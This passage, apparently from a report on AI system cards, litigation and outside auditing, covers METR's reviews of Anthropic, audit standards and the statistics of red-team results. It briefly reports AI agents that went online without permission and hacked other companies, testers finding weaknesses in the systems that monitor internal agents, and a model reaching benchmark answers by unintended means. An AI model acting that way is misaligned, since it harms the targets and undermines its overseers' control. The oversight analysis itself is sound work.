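Companies also publish because they have promised to, though two cases from 2025 show how weakly such promises can constrain them. Google and xAI had both signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google still released Gemini 2.5 Pro while its model card was "forthcoming". In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. It published a model card in August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticized it.

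Both companies published eventually, so the pressure worked to some extent. But it came after the launch, from journalists and specialists rather than customers, and people used each model for weeks before they could read about its risks.

A company draws less suspicion for withholding a report if it calls the report "forthcoming." As in Dye's model, readers can't tell whether the company dislikes its results or hasn't finished writing them up. The innocent explanation grows less plausible as the delay lengthens, but by then the launch is over and fewer people are paying attention.

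A launch date can also limit how much evidence a company gathers. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before. The state also alleges that OpenAI replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. Members of the team responsible for catastrophic risks later described the process as "squeezed". If this is right, the deadline kept bad news out of the public documents partly because it left staff too little time to find it.

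### Do lawsuits quote system cards?

Bad news that a company publishes about its own model can be used against it in a lawsuit. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5 on August 7, and Raine's parents sued the company on August 26. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* reports that the suit uses figures from the new card. GPT-4o had succeeded in 100% of single-prompt self-harm tests, but in only 73.5% of tests with longer conversations, which were closer to real use.

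According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the family argues that the card revealed a "critical defect" in GPT-4o. OpenAI had built a better test for GPT-5, and the result became evidence about the older model. If the company had kept testing with single prompts, its records would have shown only the 100% score.

This could discourage a cautious company from improving its tests, or from publishing the old model's score beside the new one's. But the family also alleges that OpenAI should have tested long conversations before releasing GPT-4o, so a company that responded by testing less would be doing what the family sued OpenAI for.

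Florida quotes an older document, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which was published in the same file as the first GPT-4 system card. The report warns that the model may give "advice on committing crimes" when a user's request is unsafe. The state argues that this warning shows OpenAI has known about the danger for years. OpenAI's knowledge matters because Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

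OpenAI's explanation of a faulty GPT-4o update has also been used against the company. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida quotes the phrase, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) presents it as an admission. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reports that in October 2026 Kansas cited what OpenAI had "recently admitted" about AI agents that went online without permission and hacked other companies.

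### Silence is not safe either

Kansas and seven other states sued OpenAI on October 14. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes their shared allegation that OpenAI advertised its chatbot as safe although the design put children and other vulnerable people in danger. The states also allege that OpenAI misled users about how well it had tested the chatbot, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims.

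Texas filed a similar suit the same month. The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) describes the state's claim that OpenAI did not tell users about the risk of inaccurate or harmful answers. Florida's suit also lists a failure to warn among OpenAI's alleged deceptive acts, though it quotes one of the company's warnings elsewhere.

These positions are less contradictory than they look. Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT helping with farms, car repairs and health care without mentioning that it can be wrong. Few people who see those advertisements will read a technical report. A warning in such a report may help prove that the company knew about a danger without proving that it told its users. If courts accept this, OpenAI gets the legal disadvantages of disclosure and few of the advantages. It could reduce the problem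 by putting warnings in the product and its advertising, where users would see them. It could also publish less, but that would help only OpenAI.

The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI says it has introduced protections suited to users' ages and will keep improving them. Lawsuits have evidently not stopped the company from publishing unflattering results. Its card for GPT-6 Astra, released a year after the Raine suit, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But outsiders can't see what the company's lawyers removed from a draft.

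Investigations make hiding a bad result less attractive because officials can subpoena internal documents. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* describes a June 2026 demand from New York's attorney general that covered advertising, policies on minors and the model's tendency to flatter users. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that expects investigators to see a bad test result may prefer to publish it first, with an explanation.

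### Investors as readers

Anthropic is planning a share offering that could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. OpenAI is also preparing to go public. Under US securities law, buyers of newly offered shares can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. This encourages companies to list everything that might go wrong, since shareholders can't easily complain about a risk the company described.

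That is a strong reason to disclose, but it favors general warnings. A company could protect itself by stating that AI models may behave in harmful and unexpected ways, without disclosing how often its own model does. System cards contain the specific results, and shareholders' lawyers can compare them with the prospectus. A company about to sell shares therefore has good reason to make the two documents consistent, either by making the prospectus more candid or the cards blander.

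The offering also makes bad news more expensive for Anthropic's shareholders. If an alarming result lowered a valuation of $1.4 trillion by 1%, they would lose $14 billion, far more than any penalty under the disclosure laws. The maximum under SB 53, for example, is $1 million per violation. Many of the employees who write and approve the cards presumably own shares. None of this shows that Anthropic has changed a card because of its offering.

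### Are frightening findings a form of advertising?

Some critics think the alarming results are good for business, because a model that can break into well-protected computers must be very capable, and customers want capable models. Under the disclosure theory, these companies would be among those that gain by publishing. Candor and advertising can both produce alarming findings, so telling them apart requires looking at other differences between them.

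| Evidence | If the aim is advertising | If the aim is candor |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in the cards | Mostly impressive, dangerous abilities | Also dull or embarrassing defects |
| Where the findings appear | Launch announcements and advertisements | Wherever affected people will see them |
| Results the company withheld | Mostly dull or embarrassing defects | No consistent pattern |
| Response when warnings become costly | Fewer warnings | About as many warnings |

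Many findings in the cards have no obvious sales value. No customer wants a model that is less honest under pressure. Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally left a dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training, which makes the company look careless rather than powerful. Findings about cyberattack skills are harder to judge, since a security firm may want to buy the same ability that worries everyone else.

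OpenAI's consumer advertising doesn't fit the marketing theory well either. The advertisements in Florida's complaint present ChatGPT as helpful and reliable. If fear sold subscriptions, the company would presumably use it there. Still, the intended audience for a frightening finding could be investors, governments or business customers, who don't choose a product because of consumer advertising.

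The best evidence would come from companies' internal records. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report counts against the theory that the report was marketing, since a company trying to impress investors would not have understated its progress. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for secrecy. Lawsuits may eventually allow more comparisons between public reports and internal records, because plaintiffs can demand drafts and internal messages.

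Plaintiffs can now use a company's warnings about AI against it in court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the suit cites company leaders' own statements that AI could destroy civilization. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* gives two examples: Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world, and a 2025 suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there was a 25% chance of disaster.

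If executives and system cards become more reassuring now that plaintiffs use their warnings in court, the earlier warnings will look more like publicity, though a sincere company might also change its tone on its lawyers' advice. Actions that set back a company's own business are better evidence of sincerity. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A company is unlikely to halt work on its next product just for publicity, but OpenAI may also have meant the pause to influence the judge.

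One person can have both motives. According to Florida's complaint, Altman's 2015 remark continued with the prediction that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". A warning can be good publicity and still be true, so the company's motive is a poor reason to dismiss a well-supported finding. The motive is more useful for guessing what the company left out. A company that benefits from looking powerful has little to gain by reporting that its image generator failed a child-safety test, and Kale and colleagues found almost no such results in the cards they read.

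## What can outside testers and auditors add?

Readers of a system card can't see the tests a developer dropped or the passages its lawyers cut. Outside testers and auditors to whom the developer gives access can see some of this material and tell readers whether it would change the card's conclusions. But developers use "external" for several kinds of help, and some of these outsiders see very little.

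### Four kinds of outside assessment

In contracted testing, a specialist group tests a model under an agreement with the developer, usually shortly before release, and the developer summarizes the results in its card. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run similar tests with public money. In a review of unpublished evidence, an outsider reads the developer's internal material and judges whether it supports the published conclusion. In an audit, an auditor checks the company against a written standard. The table shows typical terms, which vary by case.

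| Assessment | Who chooses the scope | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted testing | Developer and tester, by agreement | Usually the developer, though some testers refuse payment | The model, for a limited time | The contract decides, and the developer writes the card |
| Government testing | The agency, within what the developer or the law allows | Taxpayers | The model, often before release | The agency, within confidentiality rules |
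| Review of unpublished evidence | The developer offers a document or a question, and the reviewer decides what to ask | Donors, in METR's case | Unredacted reports, internal data and staff | The reviewer writes the review, and the developer may redact secrets |
| Audit against a standard | The standard sets a minimum | In many industries, the audited company | Whatever the standard requires | The standard or the law |

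Suppose Larch, the invented company with the virology test, invites all four. The contracted testers could repeat the test and see whether they also get 55. Government testers might know from classified intelligence which laboratory problems real attackers struggle with, and ask the model about those. A reviewer with access to Larch's records could find a worrying test result that was missing from the card. An auditor could check whether Larch had installed the filter that its own framework required.

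Outside testers and auditors mostly get access because the company lets them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, complain that developers grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the testing or audit. The European Commission is an exception because it can now evaluate a model on its own authority.

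One organization may do several of these jobs. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and attacks on the companies' defenses. For three weeks, a METR employee attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's system and also found new ones. If the companies didn't know of these weaknesses, they could not have disclosed them even in an honest report.

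### What should an assessment say about itself?

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed that every assessment come with a statement of who carried it out and under what conditions, either as a separate document or as a section of a system card. The researchers used 25 earlier papers to decide what the statement should contain, then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive).

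| Feature | What the assessors should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Their expertise, track record and possible biases | 0.75 |
| What | The purpose, whether they tested the model alone or with its tools, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The set-up and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access | The version of the model, its safeguards, and the time, computing power and money available | 0.35 |
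| Integrity | How the developer chose them, who paid and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

Staufer and colleagues also want assessors to justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations. Eighteen of the 20 reports discussed limitations, but only 12 stated assumptions.

Only seven reports mentioned the testers' access or resources. Many results are therefore hard to interpret, because a tester who found nothing in two days with a fully protected model has shown much less than one who found nothing in a month with a version without refusals. No report included what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training.

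Integrity was the weakest area. Just three reports, all from developers, covered how the company had selected or paid people, and they mostly described the people who took the tests to provide a human baseline, not the assessors. The seven reports by outside bodies (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes) all scored zero on integrity. Across all features, those seven averaged about 0.98, compared with about 0.80 for the 13 developers' reports, so the outsiders were only slightly better at describing the conditions of their own work.

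When a report says only that an "independent firm" found no serious problem, readers can't tell whether the developer approached five firms and hired the most lenient. Leaving out how the firm was chosen and paid doesn't prove a conflict of interest. METR, for example, accepts no money from AI companies, and reporting that would have reassured readers.

The scores measure what the reports disclose, not how good the assessments were. A team that said nobody had reviewed its work, and explained why, would get full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their three-point scale is crude and that better reporting takes time that small teams may need for testing. Some of the ten experts they interviewed said that people mostly judge evaluators by reputation and impressions of their work. This may be good enough while there are only a few well-known groups, but it will work less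 well if dozens of firms enter the market.

Most of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined do not call for the missing information. Eight call for disclosure about integrity, and only two call for disclosure about access.

### How much assurance does an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues go further and propose audits of whole companies. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, outsiders with deep and secure access to unpublished information would rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit would also cover models used only inside the company, protection against theft, and how managers make safety decisions.

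Because audits differ in depth, the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means that the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Evidence behind the conclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, with conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
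| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence can include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor at the lowest level might test a copy of Larch's chatbot and accept the company's word that customers get the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor could ask for the records of every virology run and interview the staff who chose which score to publish. A thorough auditor would probably find the score of 55 even if Larch had published only the 28.

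To rule out deception, the auditor would need to confirm independently that the copy was the real chatbot and that Larch had not deleted any records. Both are difficult to confirm with software, since Larch could swap one version for another in minutes. Auditors have no established way to solve this, so Brundage and colleagues propose research and pilot projects for the two highest levels.

They also want audit conclusions to expire when important assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major update. This would fix a problem that none of the 20 reports in the *Audit Cards* sample addressed. To protect independence, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as a US board already does for accountants.

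Several contributors work at organizations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to ask for evidence that audits reduce harm, though not to reject the proposal. The comparison with accounting offers limited reassurance, because auditors have approved the accounts of companies that later collapsed in fraud.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

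METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what this kind of access adds. The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded in October 2025 that misaligned actions by the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with reviews by its own staff and by METR. METR read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, sent written questions and interviewed employees. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

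The next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also judged how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were convincing, whether the company had fairly balanced those reasons against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing material was important. Ordinary readers can't make most of these judgments because they can't see what was removed.

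Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, so METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions, with an appendix on the differences. This is useful because a single review of the final version would have hidden the weaknesses Anthropic had fixed.

In May, METR disagreed with Anthropic more openly. It reviewed the section of the February 2026 risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That finding does not mean the risk was high. METR also published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

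#### The August report and the factor of two

The clearest comparison between what a reviewer saw and what the public saw comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two wordings side by side. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was a little under two. Anthropic suspected this estimate was too high rather than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR got 1.97 using one of the main indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

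Anthropic's public sentence is consistent with its central estimate, so a fact-checker with the private report might have approved it. But the sentence still misled readers, who could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5 and had no hint that the company considered a factor above two plausible. To find this kind of problem, a reviewer needs to see the estimate and its uncertainty as well as the published sentence.

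METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

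The estimate rests partly on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

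METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. It was more confident in ruling out growth in the computing power used for training as a cause, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

#### What the public could not check

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

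| | What METR saw | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | The full text, a draft internal review and answers to its questions | The report without five passages, and METR's opinion of the redactions |
| Acceleration in the August report | The central estimate and Anthropic's doubts about it | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| METR's November assessment | Internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviews with researchers | The conclusions, some of the supporting figures and a table describing the redactions |

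Full access did not settle the question for METR either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had worked with complete independence, and he stood by the redactions. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed more about how much the public should learn about the rate of progress than about the rate itself.

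Readers missed less in METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 than in November 2026, when they could not see most of the best evidence. Lucas Sato of METR listed the GPT-5 redactions, which included details of an assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and explained that none had affected the conclusions.

### Pressures on independence

#### Time and staff

Testers often have to finish before a launch date they didn't choose. Experts told Staufer and colleagues in interviews that the time a good evaluation needs conflicts with the commercial pressure to release a model. METR shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on August 1, 2025, six days before OpenAI published the system card. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had less than a week to investigate, fix the model and test it again, unless it postponed the launch.

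A review that isn't tied to a launch date can take longer, as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show, but it covers only part of the company. METR lists reviews of two sections of the August risk report, on misalignment and on automated research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and urged the Trust to request one next time.

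In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same level of access as employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security specialists. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed it but objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. With so much material to review, the six researchers will spend much of their time reading.

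Krell is right that six researchers can't inspect everything, but they don't have to if they, rather than the company, choose what to examine and give no warning. Staff who don't know which records an outsider will open have a reason to keep all of them accurate.

#### Money and access

Donations pay for most of METR's work. According to its page *About METR*, it accepts no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does get substantial free use of the companies' models for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably do without any one of these arrangements.

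However, money can't replace access. An assessor who offends a developer may not get access next time, and the public would never know which criticisms it had softened to avoid that. So far, METR hasn't obviously lost access at Anthropic because of its criticism. The company gave it employee-level access five months after the unfavorable May review. But this is one company and one unusually prominent evaluator. A small firm with a single large client would find it much harder to publish a harsh report.

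The wider research literature seems to offer little independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. One person coded this small pilot sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs up to almost 28%.

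#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which gives both sides, reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

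The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whether that happened, or whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly. Either way, other employees may now answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously. A written agreement on what staff may disclose, with protection for those who follow it, would reduce the risk for both sides. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for outside researchers and auditors who act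 in good faith.

### The White House deadline

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

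The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before those standards are due. Someone has to decide soon whether the auditors will check compliance with the standards or do something broader. The term "external auditor" could cover both an accountant who checks that a safety team exists and a group that tests whether the company's safeguards work. A hiring date also doesn't settle how much the auditors may see, whether they can publish unfavorable findings, or what would disqualify a firm that sells other services to the same company.

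The four assurance levels could help fill this gap. If the standards required AAL-2, a company could not comply by giving an auditor only its published system card and a few supporting documents. But the accord is voluntary, and few organizations have the staff for that kind of work. METR's eleven-week assessment of one question at one company took about 27 person-weeks. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will compete for a small number of qualified people, and may hire large consulting firms that know more about controls than AI.

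### Can tiered access replace publication?

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, and the law already lets them redact some material from public reports. Under tiered access, the most sensitive evidence goes to a few people both sides trust, and wider groups get less detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. For especially sensitive material, part of the audit team could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

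Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research on the same principle. METR also sorts its internal information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

Larch could disclose its virology test in tiers. Approved biologists would read all 100 questions and the chatbot's answers. The California authorities might get the scores with a description of each question, and the public would get the scores with a statement from the biologists. In that statement, the biologists should explain who they are, what they saw, whether they agree with Larch's conclusion and whether the missing details would change a reader's view. Saying only that "external experts reviewed the results" would leave out almost all of this information.

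Tiered access creates security risks because every outsider with access to secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but a small nonprofit will find it hard to match the defenses of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

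A harder problem is that the public must now trust the reviewer instead of the developer. After the November redactions, an outside statistician could not use METR's data to check the 1.9 figure. A second reviewer with the same access could, and could publish any disagreement without revealing the data. The same conclusion from two groups working separately would give readers much better evidence than a conclusion from one, particularly if the developer had not chosen both groups.

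## How should an auditor read and check a report?

A safety report mixes measurements, interpretations and promises, often in one paragraph, and an auditor has to separate them before checking any. The procedure below suits both a regulator who can see unpublished records and an outsider who has only the public card, though the outsider will be left with more claims they cannot verify.

1. List every safety claim in the report.
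2. Identify the exact model version and safeguards that each claim covers.
3. Trace each claim to a test, a threshold and the inference that connects them.
4. Mark the missing links.
5. Compare the report with the company's safety framework and its previous report.
6. Log the redactions and the absent subjects.
7. Request the missing evidence.
8. Rerun the tests that outsiders can repeat.
9. Record what stays unverified.

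Suppose that Larch, the invented company with the virology test, releases a second chatbot called Larch 2. Its system card contains this paragraph:

> Larch 2 scored 31 on our virology test, below the expert average of 40. Our testers also made 20 attempts to get advice on growing dangerous viruses past the biology filter, and none succeeded. The filter prevents people from misusing Larch 2 to make biological weapons. We judge the biological risk of this release to be low. [Test details removed.]

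### What does each claim cover?

The paragraph contains three safety claims: Larch 2 is worse at virology than experts, the filter prevents misuse, and the remaining risk is low. The evidence is the score of 31 and the 20 failed attempts. An auditor should copy the claims word for word, because a paraphrase can easily make them stronger or weaker.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) sorts such claims into nine types, including claims about capability, safeguards and residual risk (the risk left after safeguards). Sorting them helps because different types need different evidence. A low score on a virology test may support a claim about capability, but it is not evidence that a filter works. Some claims are only implied. For example, Larch never states that it tested the version it released, yet all three claims depend on this.

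The next step is to find out which version and safeguards Larch means. An auditor can't tell from the card whether the version that scored 31 could refuse questions, or whether the filter also runs for businesses that build products on the model. The same check is needed for real cards, such as Anthropic's September card, which covers Fable 5.1, which is on general release, and Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can reach directly. They are the same model, but a claim about the safeguards on one may not hold for the other.

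A reported result can also come from an earlier version of the model. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic describes a trial in which people planned how to obtain a biological weapon, some of them with help from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was "likely less capable" than the final model. The auditor should record the result under the version that produced it, even though Anthropic didn't expect further testing to change its decision and may have been right.

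An auditor should save a dated copy of the model card before starting, because the company may later correct a figure that the audit relies on. Seventeen days after publishing the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered one web-research score from 74.72% to 74.01%, because a better check had found nine more answers that the model reached by unintended means.

### From the test to the conclusion

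For the claim about capability, Larch provides a test (the virology questions), a threshold (the experts' 40) and an inference (a model below the threshold is less capable than the experts). It doesn't provide the test conditions, which the STREAM standard would require. These conditions matter a great deal, because Larch's first chatbot scored 28 or 55 depending on how hard the staff tried.

Larch never states how many successful attacks on the filter would be too many. The claim that the risk is low has no test of its own and presumably rests on the other two claims, but Larch doesn't explain how. If the argument needs both a weak model and a strong filter, one failure would undermine the conclusion, but it might not if either is enough. The auditor records that this link is missing instead of guessing which argument Larch intended.

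#### What can 20 failed attacks show?

Let p be the chance that a single attack gets past the filter. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

With a one-sided 95% bound, the testers' result is compatible with a filter that lets through up to about 14% of attacks. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, here 3/20, or 15%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this rule of thumb to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

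Real attackers can also try more than once. If each attack has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At the 14% bound, it is about 78%. A filter with a 5% failure rate would have a 36% chance of passing Larch's test of 20 attacks without a failure.

The bound assumes that the attempts were independent, which is generous. If the testers had only five methods and tried each one four times, with the same outcome every time, the evidence would amount to about five independent attempts, and the bound would rise to 45%.

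More attempts help, but it takes many to test for rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that zero harmful answers to 520 prompts gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, a company would need 2,995 prompts without a failure. A company that reports zero failures already has the figures it needs to publish the bound beside that result.

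The auditor also has to find out what the company counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that the denominators behind zero and near-zero results in developers' documents meant different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic figure counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. The auditor can't put any of these numbers straight into the formula above. A score of 0% without a denominator is even less useful, because the company may have rounded it down from a small number.

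The word "prevents" is far too strong for the evidence so far on Larch's filter. The filter stopped 20 attacks by the company's own testers, and if those attacks were independent, similar ones succeed less than about 14% of the time.

### Comparing the card with the framework and the last report

Larch's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that does as well as the experts. It doesn't specify whether this means the model's ordinary score or its score after the staff have brought out its full ability, so a score of 31 complies with the framework as written. But Larch used the higher score for its first chatbot and added the filter because of it, so the auditor has good reason to ask for the higher score again.

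When a framework is worded this loosely, a company's compliance with it means less. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluations but does not guarantee them, and lets the chief executive decide whether they happen and who carries them out. An auditor should note which sentences contain a firm duty, and who can waive it, before crediting a company with compliance.

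Version numbers don't always show which earlier model is the right comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares the model mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking, because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. The model's cybersecurity safeguards build on those of GPT-5.3 Codex, so an auditor needs both earlier cards.

Sometimes a company changes how it grades a test. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that people with the model's help scored about 2.1 times as high on the weapons-planning exercise as people without it. In the next card, which used an updated grading scheme, the figure was 1.53 for the same model and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. An auditor who compared each model's figure from its own card would think that Sonnet 4 helped people less than its predecessor did, when under the same grading scheme it helped slightly more.

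Test conditions can also change between trials. In a later trial, virology experts with access to Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, about a third more than the 0.498 in an earlier trial with Opus 4, but they had four days instead of two. Compared with control groups given the same time, the advantage grew only from 1.82 to 1.97 times. Anthropic explained this in the Opus 4.5 card, which is the kind of note an auditor hopes to find.

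#### The LAB-Bench remark

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice tests on biology research. Anthropic used four of the tasks, on scientific figures, laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, and set the threshold at human level on all four. Anthropic meant the test to rule out danger, reasoning that a model below the threshold probably lacked an expert's skills.

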